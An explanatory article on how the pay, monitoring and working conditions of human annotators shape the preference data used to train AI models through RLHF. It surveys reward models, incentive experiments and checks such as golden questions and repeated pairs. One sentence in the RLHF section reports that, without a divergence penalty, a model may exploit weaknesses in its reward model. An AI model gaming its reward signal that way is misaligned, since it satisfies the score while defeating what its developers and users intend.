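# How the Incentives of People Who Supply Feedback Shape the Data Used to Train and Oversee AI

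## What is human feedback to AI models, and what do its suppliers get for it?

Human feedback to AI models consists of people's judgments about what a model produced or should have produced. Developers use these judgments to train models to give the kinds of answers people prefer, and to check the models afterwards. A feedback supplier is anyone whose judgments are used for either purpose. Some suppliers are annotators, who are paid to label, compare, correct or grade model outputs. Others are users who press a button under an answer and get nothing for it. Researchers in economics and machine learning have studied how pay, monitoring, ownership of the data and collective control over it affect the feedback people supply. These effects matter because a model trained on careless or lopsided feedback can acquire the feedback's faults.

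### From one comparison to a trained model

The standard unit of feedback is the preference comparison, a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the recorded choice doesn't show which of these qualities mattered.

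Choosing one answer over another does not mean the chosen answer is right. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen. Both may be wrong, and a model can still learn from the pair.

From many such choices a developer trains a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, predicting how much people will like the answer. Most developers connect these scores to the choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

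P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change that chance, because the formula uses only the gap. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training starts from people's actual choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 people in 100 chose A, the fitted gap is about 1.

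The fitting procedure gives surprising choices more weight. When the gap is 1, a vote for A pushes it up with a force of 0.27, and a vote for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73 (these are the slopes of the log-likelihood that training maximises). So at this gap, one careless vote for the worse answer cancels more than two careful votes for the better one.

The formula assumes that each answer has one score, the same for everybody, because r doesn't depend on who is judging. It also assumes that the person compares the two answers with some random error, errs less often as the gap between the scores widens, and reports the result. The formula therefore treats the choices of someone who clicked at random, someone who hid a real opinion and someone with a considered minority taste in the same way, as noise around a common score.

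Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the step that puts the reward model to use. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved and τ sets how much that movement costs. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better. The main alternative, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs themselves: it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model. Its derivation still rests on Bradley–Terry, so the assumptions about the chooser come along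 with it.

### Other forms of feedback

A comparison with two outcomes carries at most one bit of information. Some developers ask for more, for instance by having annotators use a five- or eight-point scale to rate how strongly they prefer one answer. According to Lambert, early projects that collected these ratings still reduced them to a win or loss before training the reward model. In those projects, an annotator's choice between "slightly better" and "much better" had no effect on the reward model's scores.

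Other forms of feedback give more information about what the model should have done (the correction signal). An edit shows where an answer went wrong and what belonged there. A written ideal answer gives the model a complete example to imitate, and developers use such answers in a stage of training before RLHF. Written answers cost more than comparisons because recognising the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one.

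Professionals who supply feedback now often write grading criteria, or rubrics. For a tenant's question, a lawyer might write a rubric that gives a reply points for naming the notice period, citing the right statute and not promising an outcome. A person or another model can then use the rubric to grade any number of answers, so a mistake in it may affect thousands of scores.

Some of the cheapest feedback comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications, which record a user's rating of a single answer without comparing it to another. Applications also sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Lambert notes that whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to compare its models depends on the application. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest systems comes from people and how much from AI models. Many new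 projects use no human data because of its cost.

### Who supplies it, and for what return

Laboratories that train AI models usually rely on data companies to provide the people who judge the models' answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as labour middlemen that supply professionals to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. The laboratory agrees instructions and a price with the data company, which recruits the workers, assigns the tasks and reviews the results.

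Feedback work used to be mostly rote labelling. Professional gigs became more common during 2026, with platforms recruiting people at $100 an hour or more to review AI-generated work or demonstrate how they approach a problem (Malone, 2026, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*). Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

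Those rates make headlines, but the median across the market was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. These figures come from *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) by the job board AITraining.jobs, which drew on 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms. The site's *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert* page lists a "Prompt & Response Evaluator" job, about the closest to the comparison work described above, at $40 to $70. Rates vary widely by platform. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst.

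All of these figures come from advertisements. They exclude jobs that state no rate, and they do not show how many hours a recruit will get, which may matter more to a worker than the rate. The job board also discloses that it may earn commission when people sign up through its links. Mercor claims to pay out $4 million a day and to have more than five million experts in its network. If both numbers are right, that averages at most 80 cents a day per expert, so most of them cannot be earning anything on a given day. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for a feature, and Longreads, summarising it, describes the labour as low-paying and precarious. That is hard to reconcile with the advertised rates unless workers get few hours or the rates do not last.

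The contracts are short as well. In undated advice to buyers, Mercor's *Incentive Structures* recommends hiring annotators as independent contractors because project lengths are unpredictable. Contractors in the United States generally go without health insurance, paid leave and minimum-wage protection.

Some data workers earn much less. In the survey behind *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), workers earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms, while the national minimum wage was $147. The comparison is a little unfair because they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, earning roughly $1.10 an hour. Still, three quarters of them depended on that income to pay their bills. The survey covered data work more broadly than feedback on language models, and not all respondents were judging chatbot answers.

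Users receive no money for their feedback. They get the service, sometimes for free, and perhaps a better answer next time. A user who presses thumbs-down may simply be annoyed. Volunteers who contribute to public datasets have other motives, such as interest in the task or a wish to see their language or community in the data.

### Effort, honesty and representativeness

Feedback can fail in quite different ways, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another.

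Effort is the care behind a judgment. It can be measured as η, the share of items an annotator judges with care, from 0 to 1. Suppose she flips a coin on the rest. In the earlier pair, careful people choose A 73% of the time. If η is 0.5, the recorded share drops to about 62%, and a reward model fitted to those choices still scores A higher, but by 0.47 instead of the true gap of 1. An annotator who saves time by always picking the longer answer does more harm than one who flips coins, because her errors all favor longer answers and collecting more of her judgments doesn't average them out.

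An annotator is honest when she reports what she thinks. She may read two answers closely and conclude that B is better, but mark A because she expects the reviewer who checks her work to favour it. She has put in enough effort, but the buyer, who paid for her own judgment, gets her guess about the reviewer's.

Representativeness is how closely the judgments in a dataset match those of the people the model should serve. In the Egyptian survey, 76% of the workers were men. In an unrealistic case where every man prefers one answer to a question and every woman prefers the other, the Bradley–Terry gap would be zero among users split evenly by sex. The gap would be 1.15 if fitted to this workforce's judgments, a clearer preference than in the example of A and B, even if every annotator were careful and honest.

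Buyers of feedback will sometimes want an expert rather than a representative sample. One pharmacist's judgement of a drug's safe dose is more useful than that of a cross-section of patients, but the patients are better judges of whether the explanation was clear or condescending. A single choice between two medical answers combines both questions, so the shift towards professional annotators lets the professionals' judgement prevail on both.

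### Hidden effort and who takes the job

Moral hazard explains why annotators may put in little effort. It arises when a worker has to make the effort and the buyer cannot see it. Suppose a comparison pays $5. An annotator who spends ten minutes reading both answers earns $30 an hour, while one who skims them for two minutes earns $150 an hour. Both submit only a click, so even annotators who are not unusually lazy or dishonest have a reason to skim.

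The data company Mercor tells buyers that annotators on piece rates take shortcuts, speed through instructions and skip hard tasks in favour of easy ones, and it recommends paying by the hour. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but rewards slowness, and it makes an annotator's care no easier to observe. Software can log how long she had two answers open, but it can hardly detect whether she was thinking about them. Mercor gives no data to support its advice, and it has a financial stake because it takes a fixed percentage of what annotators earn. Mercor concedes on the same page that this arrangement can tempt a vendor to recommend over-qualified people.

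So the laboratory faces this incentive problem with both the annotator and the vendor that supplies the annotator. By Mercor's account of its competitors' model, a vendor paid a fixed price per task gains by finding the cheapest labour and reviewing as little as it can. Lambert reports that some data companies did not deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

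Incentives also affect who takes the job. Of the Egyptian workers, 83% gave financial necessity as their main reason for being on the platforms. Short contracts put off people who can find steadier work. Among 81 workers surveyed for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), nearly all the contracts of under three months came from one company, Sama, so conditions can differ sharply between employers in the same region. Most respondents were unemployed when they answered, however, and may not be typical. People's opinions of AI can also affect whether they accept the work. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026) describes a Mercor email inviting him to write prompts and reference answers and to grade model output, an offer he calls a moral dilemma. If writers who share his dislike of AI tend to decline, the remaining graders will be friendlier to the technology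 than writers in general, and checking their work would not reveal this.

A higher pay rate can change how carefully people work or who applies, and the two effects look much alike to the buyer.

### Why the finished model cannot grade the annotator

An employer who cannot watch the work can often pay for the result, as with a salesperson on commission. In annotation, the result would be a better model, but an employer cannot use the model's improvement to measure a single annotator's work.

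The first problem is that training pools everyone's judgments. Suppose one annotator supplies 1% of a dataset and flips a coin on every item. In the earlier example, the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.99, a change no test of the finished model would detect. If every annotator flips a coin on half their items, the gap falls to 0.47. Concern for the model therefore gives each annotator little reason to be careful, even though their combined carelessness has a large effect.

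The feedback's effect on the model also appears late. Lambert describes a typical contract, a fairly small one at around $500,000, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches of data over six weeks. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. By then an annotator may have finished the project and, if on a short contract, may already be working for someone else.

Any improvement in the model also depends on the prompts, the starting model, the strength of the penalty τ, and the competence of the training team. A team new to the method can buy good comparisons and get no gain from them. Buyers commonly discard a larger share of early batches than of later ones, because they and the vendor are still settling the instructions. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data never reaches a final model. Even the most careful annotator's work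 may therefore have no effect on the model.

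## Does better pay produce more careful judgments?

Even if a laboratory cannot judge an annotator by the finished model, it can raise her rate, add a bonus for work that passes a check, or pay her by the hour instead of by the task. Any of these might count as better pay, but they give her different reasons to be careful, and experiments on them have had different results. Most of the experiments are more than ten years old and took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where people proofread articles or marked objects in pictures. These tasks have right answers, which preference comparisons usually lack, so applying the findings to feedback on AI models takes some inference.

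### What economic theory predicts

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, write a worker's expected gain from doing work of quality q as

U(q) = w × P(paid | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here w is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the effort she needs to produce work of quality q. The probabilities are her own beliefs about what the buyer will accept. She chooses the quality that makes U largest. Base pay therefore encourages care only if she thinks the buyer might reject careless work. If the buyer pays for everything, she collects w however she works, and raising w gives her no reason to read more closely.

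The earlier annotator gets $5 for a comparison and can skim it in two minutes or read it properly in ten. If she values her time at $15 an hour, the eight extra minutes cost her $2. If careful reading raises her chance of being paid from 94% to 98%, it earns her only 20 cents more on average, so she skims. The buyer would have to raise the rate to $50 to make careful reading worth her time. If the buyer instead keeps the $5 rate and adds a bonus that careful readers win 90% of the time and skimmers 50%, a bonus of $4.50 is enough. These numbers are invented, but a bonus will beat a higher rate whenever the check used to award it is good at distinguishing careful work from careless work.

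Higher pay can also encourage careful work over a longer period, because workers have more to lose if they are dropped. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage. It too works only if the buyer notices carelessness and acts on it.

Piece rates reward rushing, and hourly pay rewards slowness. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues also consider paying workers for each object they mark. Workers who cared only about money and expected no checks would then mark everything.

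### Raising the rate

In the best-known experiment on pay levels, Mason and Watts (2009) offered people a fixed payment for each task and let them stop whenever they liked. One task used images from traffic cameras, according to The Penn Gazette. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, people who were paid more completed more tasks but did not do them better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring. They suggested that people who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, and so felt no better paid than anyone else. Rogstadius and colleagues made a similar observation in 2011.

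Ho and colleagues got a different result. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 workers to find them. The job paid 50 cents. After accepting it, some workers learned that they would get another dollar regardless of how well they did. They found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who weren't told of any bonus.

Ho and colleagues think fear of rejection explains the gain. When a buyer on Mechanical Turk rejects a piece of work, the worker loses the payment and gets a lower approval rating, which other buyers use to screen applicants. To test this explanation, the researchers told some workers that finding one mistake would guarantee payment, and made sure there was one in the first few lines. Among workers with no bonus, those given the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes. On this account, earlier experimenters saw no effect of pay on quality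 because they chose tasks that people did well even for little money, or gave instructions that showed how much work was enough.

The risk of rejection may not fully explain the effect. The published differences imply that the extra dollar also led workers who had the guarantee to find about 1.5 more mistakes, even though they had nothing to gain from working harder. Perhaps they didn't believe the guarantee, or wanted to do right by a buyer who paid well. Ho and colleagues used another task to test whether a surprise payment produces extra goodwill, and workers did no better with a surprise dollar than with one announced in advance. This rules out only an effect of the surprise, so workers may still feel they owe more to a generous buyer.

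The safest assumption for a laboratory is that a higher rate brings in more hours of work and more applicants. Whether it also makes the existing annotators more careful probably depends on how much they think they could lose by being careless.

### Paying for measured quality

Ho and colleagues paid another group of proofreaders the extra dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. This group did as well as the one that got the dollar unconditionally, and was paid an average of 97 cents per person instead of $1.50. The evidence for either group's gain is fairly thin (both p-values were around 0.04, on one-sided tests), but follow-up experiments on the bonus's size and threshold add support.

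The size of the bonus mattered in a comparison of 5 cents, 50 cents and a dollar among 451 workers. The smallest bonus had little or no effect, and on average workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. This may explain why *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Shaw, Horton and Chen, found little difference between most of the fourteen social and financial schemes it compared, since the bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Workers in that study performed best when their pay depended on anticipating what other workers would answer, which is an awkward result for anyone who wants annotators' own opinions.

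The threshold mattered less. Workers did about equally well when they had to match 25% or 75% of what others had found. Requiring 100% produced no clear gain, possibly because some people gave up on reaching it.

The kind of task made the biggest difference. Ho and colleagues also asked workers to say whether pairs of images were identical, and there the bonus group beat all the others, including a group that simply got $1.50. But when 400 people transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech, bonuses did nothing, although accuracy without a bonus was only 75% and left plenty of room for improvement. Bonuses did almost nothing for 220 people transcribing handwriting, who were already getting 95% of the words right. In proofreading and image comparison, the workers who spent longer did better. In the two transcription tasks they did not. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only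 where effort does, and they recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether slower workers do better. (Slower workers may differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide.)

Feedback on AI models probably includes both tasks where more effort helps and tasks where it doesn't. An annotator who checks every citation in an answer will find errors that a skimmer misses, so a bonus could well pay for itself. If she is comparing two proofs she can't follow, trying harder may help her no more than it helps someone straining to make out an accent. And when she is asked which of two poems she prefers, another ten minutes of thought may not improve her judgment, or at least nobody could show that it had.

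Clearer instructions can improve accuracy more than a bonus does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) ran an image-labelling experiment with 307 annotators, who each received £4.50. Some could earn another £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3%, while replacing a vague standard with explicit rules raised it by 14%. Annotators given both the bonus and the rules labelled about 87% of the images correctly, but took 32% longer per image than those given neither. The rules were more cost-effective than the bonus, but they suit preference comparisons less well, because a rule that tells annotators which answer to prefer replaces the opinion the buyer wanted to collect.

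*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on how people make decisions with AI help. Of these, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and researchers typically set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb.

### "Double or nothing"

Workers who earn money for each correct answer have a reason to guess when they don't know. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip those questions instead. The buyer hides G golden questions, items with known answers, among the ordinary ones, and chooses a confidence threshold T below which workers should skip. The payment is

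minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_G

where each s is the score on one golden question: 1/T for a right answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer.

With three golden questions, a threshold of one half and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with every right answer. One wrong answer reduces it to nothing. If a worker has confidence p in her answer, giving it multiplies her expected reward by p/T, while skipping multiplies it by 1. She therefore does best to answer when p is above T and skip when it is below. Since she can't tell which questions are golden, she should treat them all this way. (For a question with two options, T has to be above one half, because even a guess is right half the time.)

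Paying nothing after a single mistake looks harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no gentler rule will do if the buyer accepts one modest condition: a worker whose attempted golden answers are all wrong gets only the minimum. They call it "no free lunch". The argument starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

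If we measure pay from the minimum, it can't be negative. By the condition, a worker who gets one golden question wrong and skips the others gets zero. Suppose she had also answered one of the skipped questions. The right-hand side of the equation is zero and neither term on the left can be negative, so both must be zero, and she gets nothing even if that answer was right. Repeating this step shows that pay is zero whenever at least one answer is wrong.

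The rule also reduces what random clicking earns. In the 80-cent example, someone who guesses at every two-option question earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents if the buyer divided the 80 cents among the golden questions and paid for each right answer.

Shah and Zhou tried the rule in nine Mechanical Turk experiments on labelling images and transcribing text and speech. In each, 35 workers received a fixed amount per right answer, 35 worked under double or nothing, and 35 worked under a version in which they also reported their confidence. Under the new rules, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower total cost. Because skipping leaves less data, Shah and Zhou also combined answers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice experiments. Double or nothing still produced fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or fewer. Shah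 and Zhou call the results preliminary because people who meet an unfamiliar payment rule for a few minutes may not respond to it as the theory assumes.

The rule requires questions with one correct answer. A buyer could apply it to preference work by using comparisons with an obvious winner as the golden questions. But a careful annotator who agrees with the buyer's answer 95% of the time would still lose her whole bonus in 40% of batches with ten golden questions. Annotators would also tend to skip close comparisons, so a reward model trained on the rest would learn mostly from clear wins and have little data for judging two answers of nearly equal quality.

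### Paying by the task or by the hour

Mao and colleagues used a task from the volunteer astronomy project Planet Hunters, whose participants look for dips in a graph of a star's brightness. A dip may mean that a planet is passing in front of the star. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they could measure accuracy, but workers' pay didn't depend on accuracy. They randomly assigned 356 workers to one of three units of pay and tried to set the rates so that hourly earnings would be about equal.

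| Unit of pay | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Share of marks that were right | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Unpaid volunteers | – | 50 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% more time on each graph than workers paid by the graph, and they were more accurate. They were also idle for about 15% of the session, compared with 10% for the others. These results give some support to Mercor's advice to pay annotators by the hour. But the researchers had limited the obvious abuses, for instance by ending a session after three minutes of inactivity and requiring at least five seconds on each graph.

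People paid by the mark drew about 1.9 marks per graph, while the other paid groups drew about 1.4. They needn't have been cheating, since many of the dips were ambiguous and someone who earns money by seeing them may honestly see more. In a pilot, different workers earned more than twice as much per mark and drew almost the same number. So what the researchers paid for affected the answers more than how much they paid. A laboratory that paid reviewers for each error they flagged in a model's answer might get the same bias, and a reward model trained on their work would learn to penalise harmless sentences.

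Volunteers found slightly more of the dips than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute got a larger share of their marks right. The volunteers' time per graph isn't strictly comparable because some of them also had to answer other questions.

### Recent tests on preference data

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Prolific in which people compared answers from language models for base pay plus a bonus for passing golden questions. The main finding was that golden questions revealed annotators' behavior better than the attention checks common in surveys. This doesn't show how much more careful the bonus made annotators. A companion study, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses contract theory to estimate how much checking such a bonus needs.

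*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) varied annotators' working conditions instead of their pay. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons used to train a reward model. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had guidelines and notes on the type of task and how subjective it was, and the reward model scored 1.1 points higher. For the third, they could also consult search engines and other AI models, and the reward model scored 3.2 points higher than with the first set. Before the test, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smaller gain may be partly chance, but the larger one is hard to explain that way. It fits Laux and colleagues' result that annotators often lack information more than motivation.

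### Can payment drive out interest?

Some researchers think payment can make feedback worse. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, argue that buyers of data rely too heavily on money and should do more to preserve intrinsic motivation, people's willingness to do a task for its interest, meaning or social value. They describe a vicious circle in which payment reduces contributors' interest in the task, so they look for the quickest way to finish. The platform responds with more money and tighter control, which makes the work feel even less voluntary. People then take shortcuts, such as handing the task to an AI model.

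Santy and colleagues' main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who already liked drawing. Some were promised a reward for drawing and got it, some got an unexpected reward, and some got nothing. Children in the first group later spent less of their free time drawing than the others, and judges rated the pictures they had made for the reward slightly lower. Santy and colleagues offer two explanations from psychology. People may infer their motives from what they did and conclude that they did it for the money, or the reward may make them feel controlled. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, whose unpaid contributors have produced some of the most useful training data.

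They ran no experiment, and their evidence is only distantly related to annotation. Comparing Wikipedia with Mechanical Turk reveals little about the effect of pay, because the two differ in almost every other way. The children in the drawing study began with an interest in drawing that rewards could weaken, whereas most of the Egyptian data workers described earlier took the work because they needed the money. Laux and colleagues point out that even the theory behind crowding-out applies mainly to work that depends on interest. Reviews of many studies consistently find that pay improves performance on boring tasks, but their findings on interesting tasks conflict. By that reasoning, crowding-out is a greater risk for a physicist who enjoys catching a model's mistakes than for someone who has already sorted a thousand pairs of customer-service replies.

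A more direct test comes from Night Knights, a labelling game whose operators offered players a valuable prize for a time. According to *Interplay of Game Incentives, Player Profiles and Task Difficulty* (2018), players classified images faster while the prize was on offer. Participation was only slightly lower afterwards than before, which suggests that the prize did not destroy players' interest. The decline may have occurred because the novelty wore off and the advertising ended.

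Crowding-out may be most likely when the payment is very small. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered questions from IQ tests. They scored higher with a large enough bonus for correct answers than with no bonus, but lower with a very small one.

People do more work when they find it meaningful. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images, at 10 cents for the first image and less for each one after. They told one group that the work would help cancer researchers find tumours, and a second group only that they were marking "objects of interest". In the first group 46% labelled five or more images, compared with 37% in the second, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. A third group heard the same description as the second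 but was also told that the researchers would throw its work away, and its accuracy was about seven percentage points lower.

The drop in the third group could show that pointless work makes people careless, but those workers also knew that nobody would check what they did, which Chandler and Kapelner note removed any incentive to be accurate. A survey afterwards suggests that the lack of checking mattered more, because the group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the "objects of interest" group did. Annotators who suspect that a buyer discards early batches of data may also conclude that nobody will check their work.

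Replacing pay with interest would also change who supplies the feedback. Santy and colleagues concede that enjoyment varies with personality and culture and that some groups would end up overrepresented, whereas money appeals to nearly everyone. They look to games as an alternative, but know of no game that has supplied machine learning data for long. Planet Hunters has a core of amateur astronomers, some of whom write their own analysis software. People with the same passion for grading answers about tenancy law would be harder to find, and volunteers would be unlikely to be typical tenants.

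### What data workers say about their conditions

American data workers describe several conditions that could make their judgments less careful, whatever they are paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Communications Workers of America wrote with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 of these workers and interviews with 15. Both organisations campaign for better treatment of these workers, and the sample is small and includes people who rate search results as well as people who judge chatbots. The survey recorded workers' views of their conditions but did not measure the quality of their work, so it can suggest how conditions might affect feedback, but not by how much.

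The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. Eight unpaid hours a week would lower the median worker's pay to about $11.75 an hour. If she is paid by the task, she also has a strong reason to rush when tasks appear.

Many respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who did said it was often too short to do the task accurately. If running over the estimate counts against workers, they have to rush even when paid by the hour, and hourly pay loses the advantage that Mao and colleagues found.

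87% also said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained for. A bonus would do little to improve these workers' judgments, since they are in much the same position as the people transcribing unfamiliar accents. The report also lists unpaid training time as a problem. Chandler and Kapelner required an unpaid three-minute video and a quiz before their task, and a quarter of the people who started did not complete a single image. Unpaid preparation may drive away the people with the best alternatives and encourage those who remain to skim the instructions.

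Another complaint is that workers don't know how they are being evaluated. This uncertainty could make them more or less careful. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found 1.9 more mistakes when the target was "25% of the typos found by the other workers" than when it was five typos, although the two targets were nearly equal. Not knowing how much was enough seems to have made them try harder. Laux and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, did worse when they had only a vague idea of what counted as a correct label. An annotator who can't tell which answers her reviewer considers good has a reason to spend her effort guessing the reviewer's preferences instead of judging the answers.

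Workers also report losing access to work. Some dismissals are surely deserved. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a worker on the platform Outlier who complained about people who cheated and then protested when they were removed. The threat of dismissal encourages care if workers believe that careful people are safe. If dismissal seems arbitrary, they have no reason to think care will protect them, and they may as well earn what they can while the work lasts. The threat can also drive away careful workers more than careless ones, who have less reason to worry. Many of the workers in Mao and colleagues' study stopped early because they weren't sure their work was good enough and feared that a rejection would damage their record.

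## How can a buyer detect and reward effort when there is no right answer?

A bonus encourages care only if the buyer can tell careful work from careless work. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, the researchers could count how many of the planted mistakes a worker had found. Preference comparisons have no such answer key. When an annotator prefers B to A, a careful person might have done the same. The buyer can instead compare her choices with an expert's, show her some pairs twice, or slip in a few pairs with an obvious winner. (It could also pay her for matching other annotators, but that may tempt her to hide her own opinion.)

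### A model of effort

Liu, Wang and colleagues worked out how much such checks can reveal about η, the share of comparisons an annotator judges with care, if she flips a coin on the rest. If careful people choose A with probability p, she chooses A with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2

When careful people split evenly, p is one half and so is her chance of choosing A, whatever her η, so a single choice in such a comparison reveals nothing about her effort. In the model, η is also the same for every comparison, although real annotators probably skimp more on the long and tedious ones.

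### Checking against an expert

Suppose an expert judges the same pair and chooses A with probability p_e. If the annotator was careful, the two agree when both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability

p × p_e + (1 − p)(1 − p_e) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

If she flipped a coin, they agree half the time. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η, and averaging over all the comparisons, gives

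P(agrees with expert) = (1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2). It measures how far a careful annotator's agreement with the expert rises above chance. If both of them were certain of every choice and always made the same one, c̄ would be 1. If their agreement were no better than chance, it would be 0.

For real comparisons, c̄ can be much closer to 0 than to 1. If the expert, like careful people in general, chooses A 73% of the time on the pair described earlier, that pair contributes only 0.21 to the average, and a careful annotator would agree with the expert on such pairs only 61% of the time. The contribution is negative when the annotator and the expert lean in opposite directions. She then agrees with the expert less often when she pays attention than when she flips a coin, so the buyer penalises her for being careful.

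Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the minimum number of expert checks needed to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who falls short. On three of their four preference datasets, the minimum was roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the buyer knows p exactly for every pair. On the fourth, Skywork, far fewer checks were enough because most pairs had a clear winner. These numbers depend on estimates of how closely people would split, and only one of the four sets of estimates came directly from human ratings. The others came from reward models or GPT-4.

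An annotator might judge 1,000 comparisons a week. If an expert has to repeat several hundred of them, the buyer could hire the expert to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the expert.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose using the annotator as her own expert. In a self-consistency check, the buyer shows her some pairs a second time and counts how often she makes the same choice. If she flips a coin, her two answers match half the time. If she is careful, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the chance that she in effect picks at random the second time despite taking care. So

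P(same answer twice) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This is the formula for expert checks with 1 − δ in place of c̄, so repeated pairs are more informative whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. They are also fairer to people with unusual tastes, who can disagree with every expert and still get a perfect score for consistency.

The formula assumes that the annotator is careful either both times she sees a pair or neither time. If she decides separately each time, η² replaces η, and someone who is careful on 80% of items would appear to be careful on 64%.

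Suppose a buyer wants to distinguish an annotator with η = 0.8 from one with η = 1, and accepts a 5% risk of error each way. If a and b are the two annotators' expected agreement rates, the number of checks needed is about

n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (b − a)]²

With δ = 0.1, the agreement rates on repeated pairs are 0.86 and 0.95, and the buyer needs about 107 repeats, which adds about a tenth to a week's work. With expert checks and c̄ = 0.3, the rates are 0.62 and 0.65, and the buyer needs about 2,800 checks. The gap between the rates is a third as wide, which alone multiplies the number of checks needed by nine. The rest of the increase is because results near 50% vary more by chance.

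### How consistent are careful people?

The advantage of repeated pairs depends on δ being small. Liu, Wang and colleagues expected it to be, setting it at 0.02 in their main simulations of pay schemes and trying values up to 0.20. An experiment on real preferences suggests a much higher figure. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on their personal information. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had first called it "slightly better".

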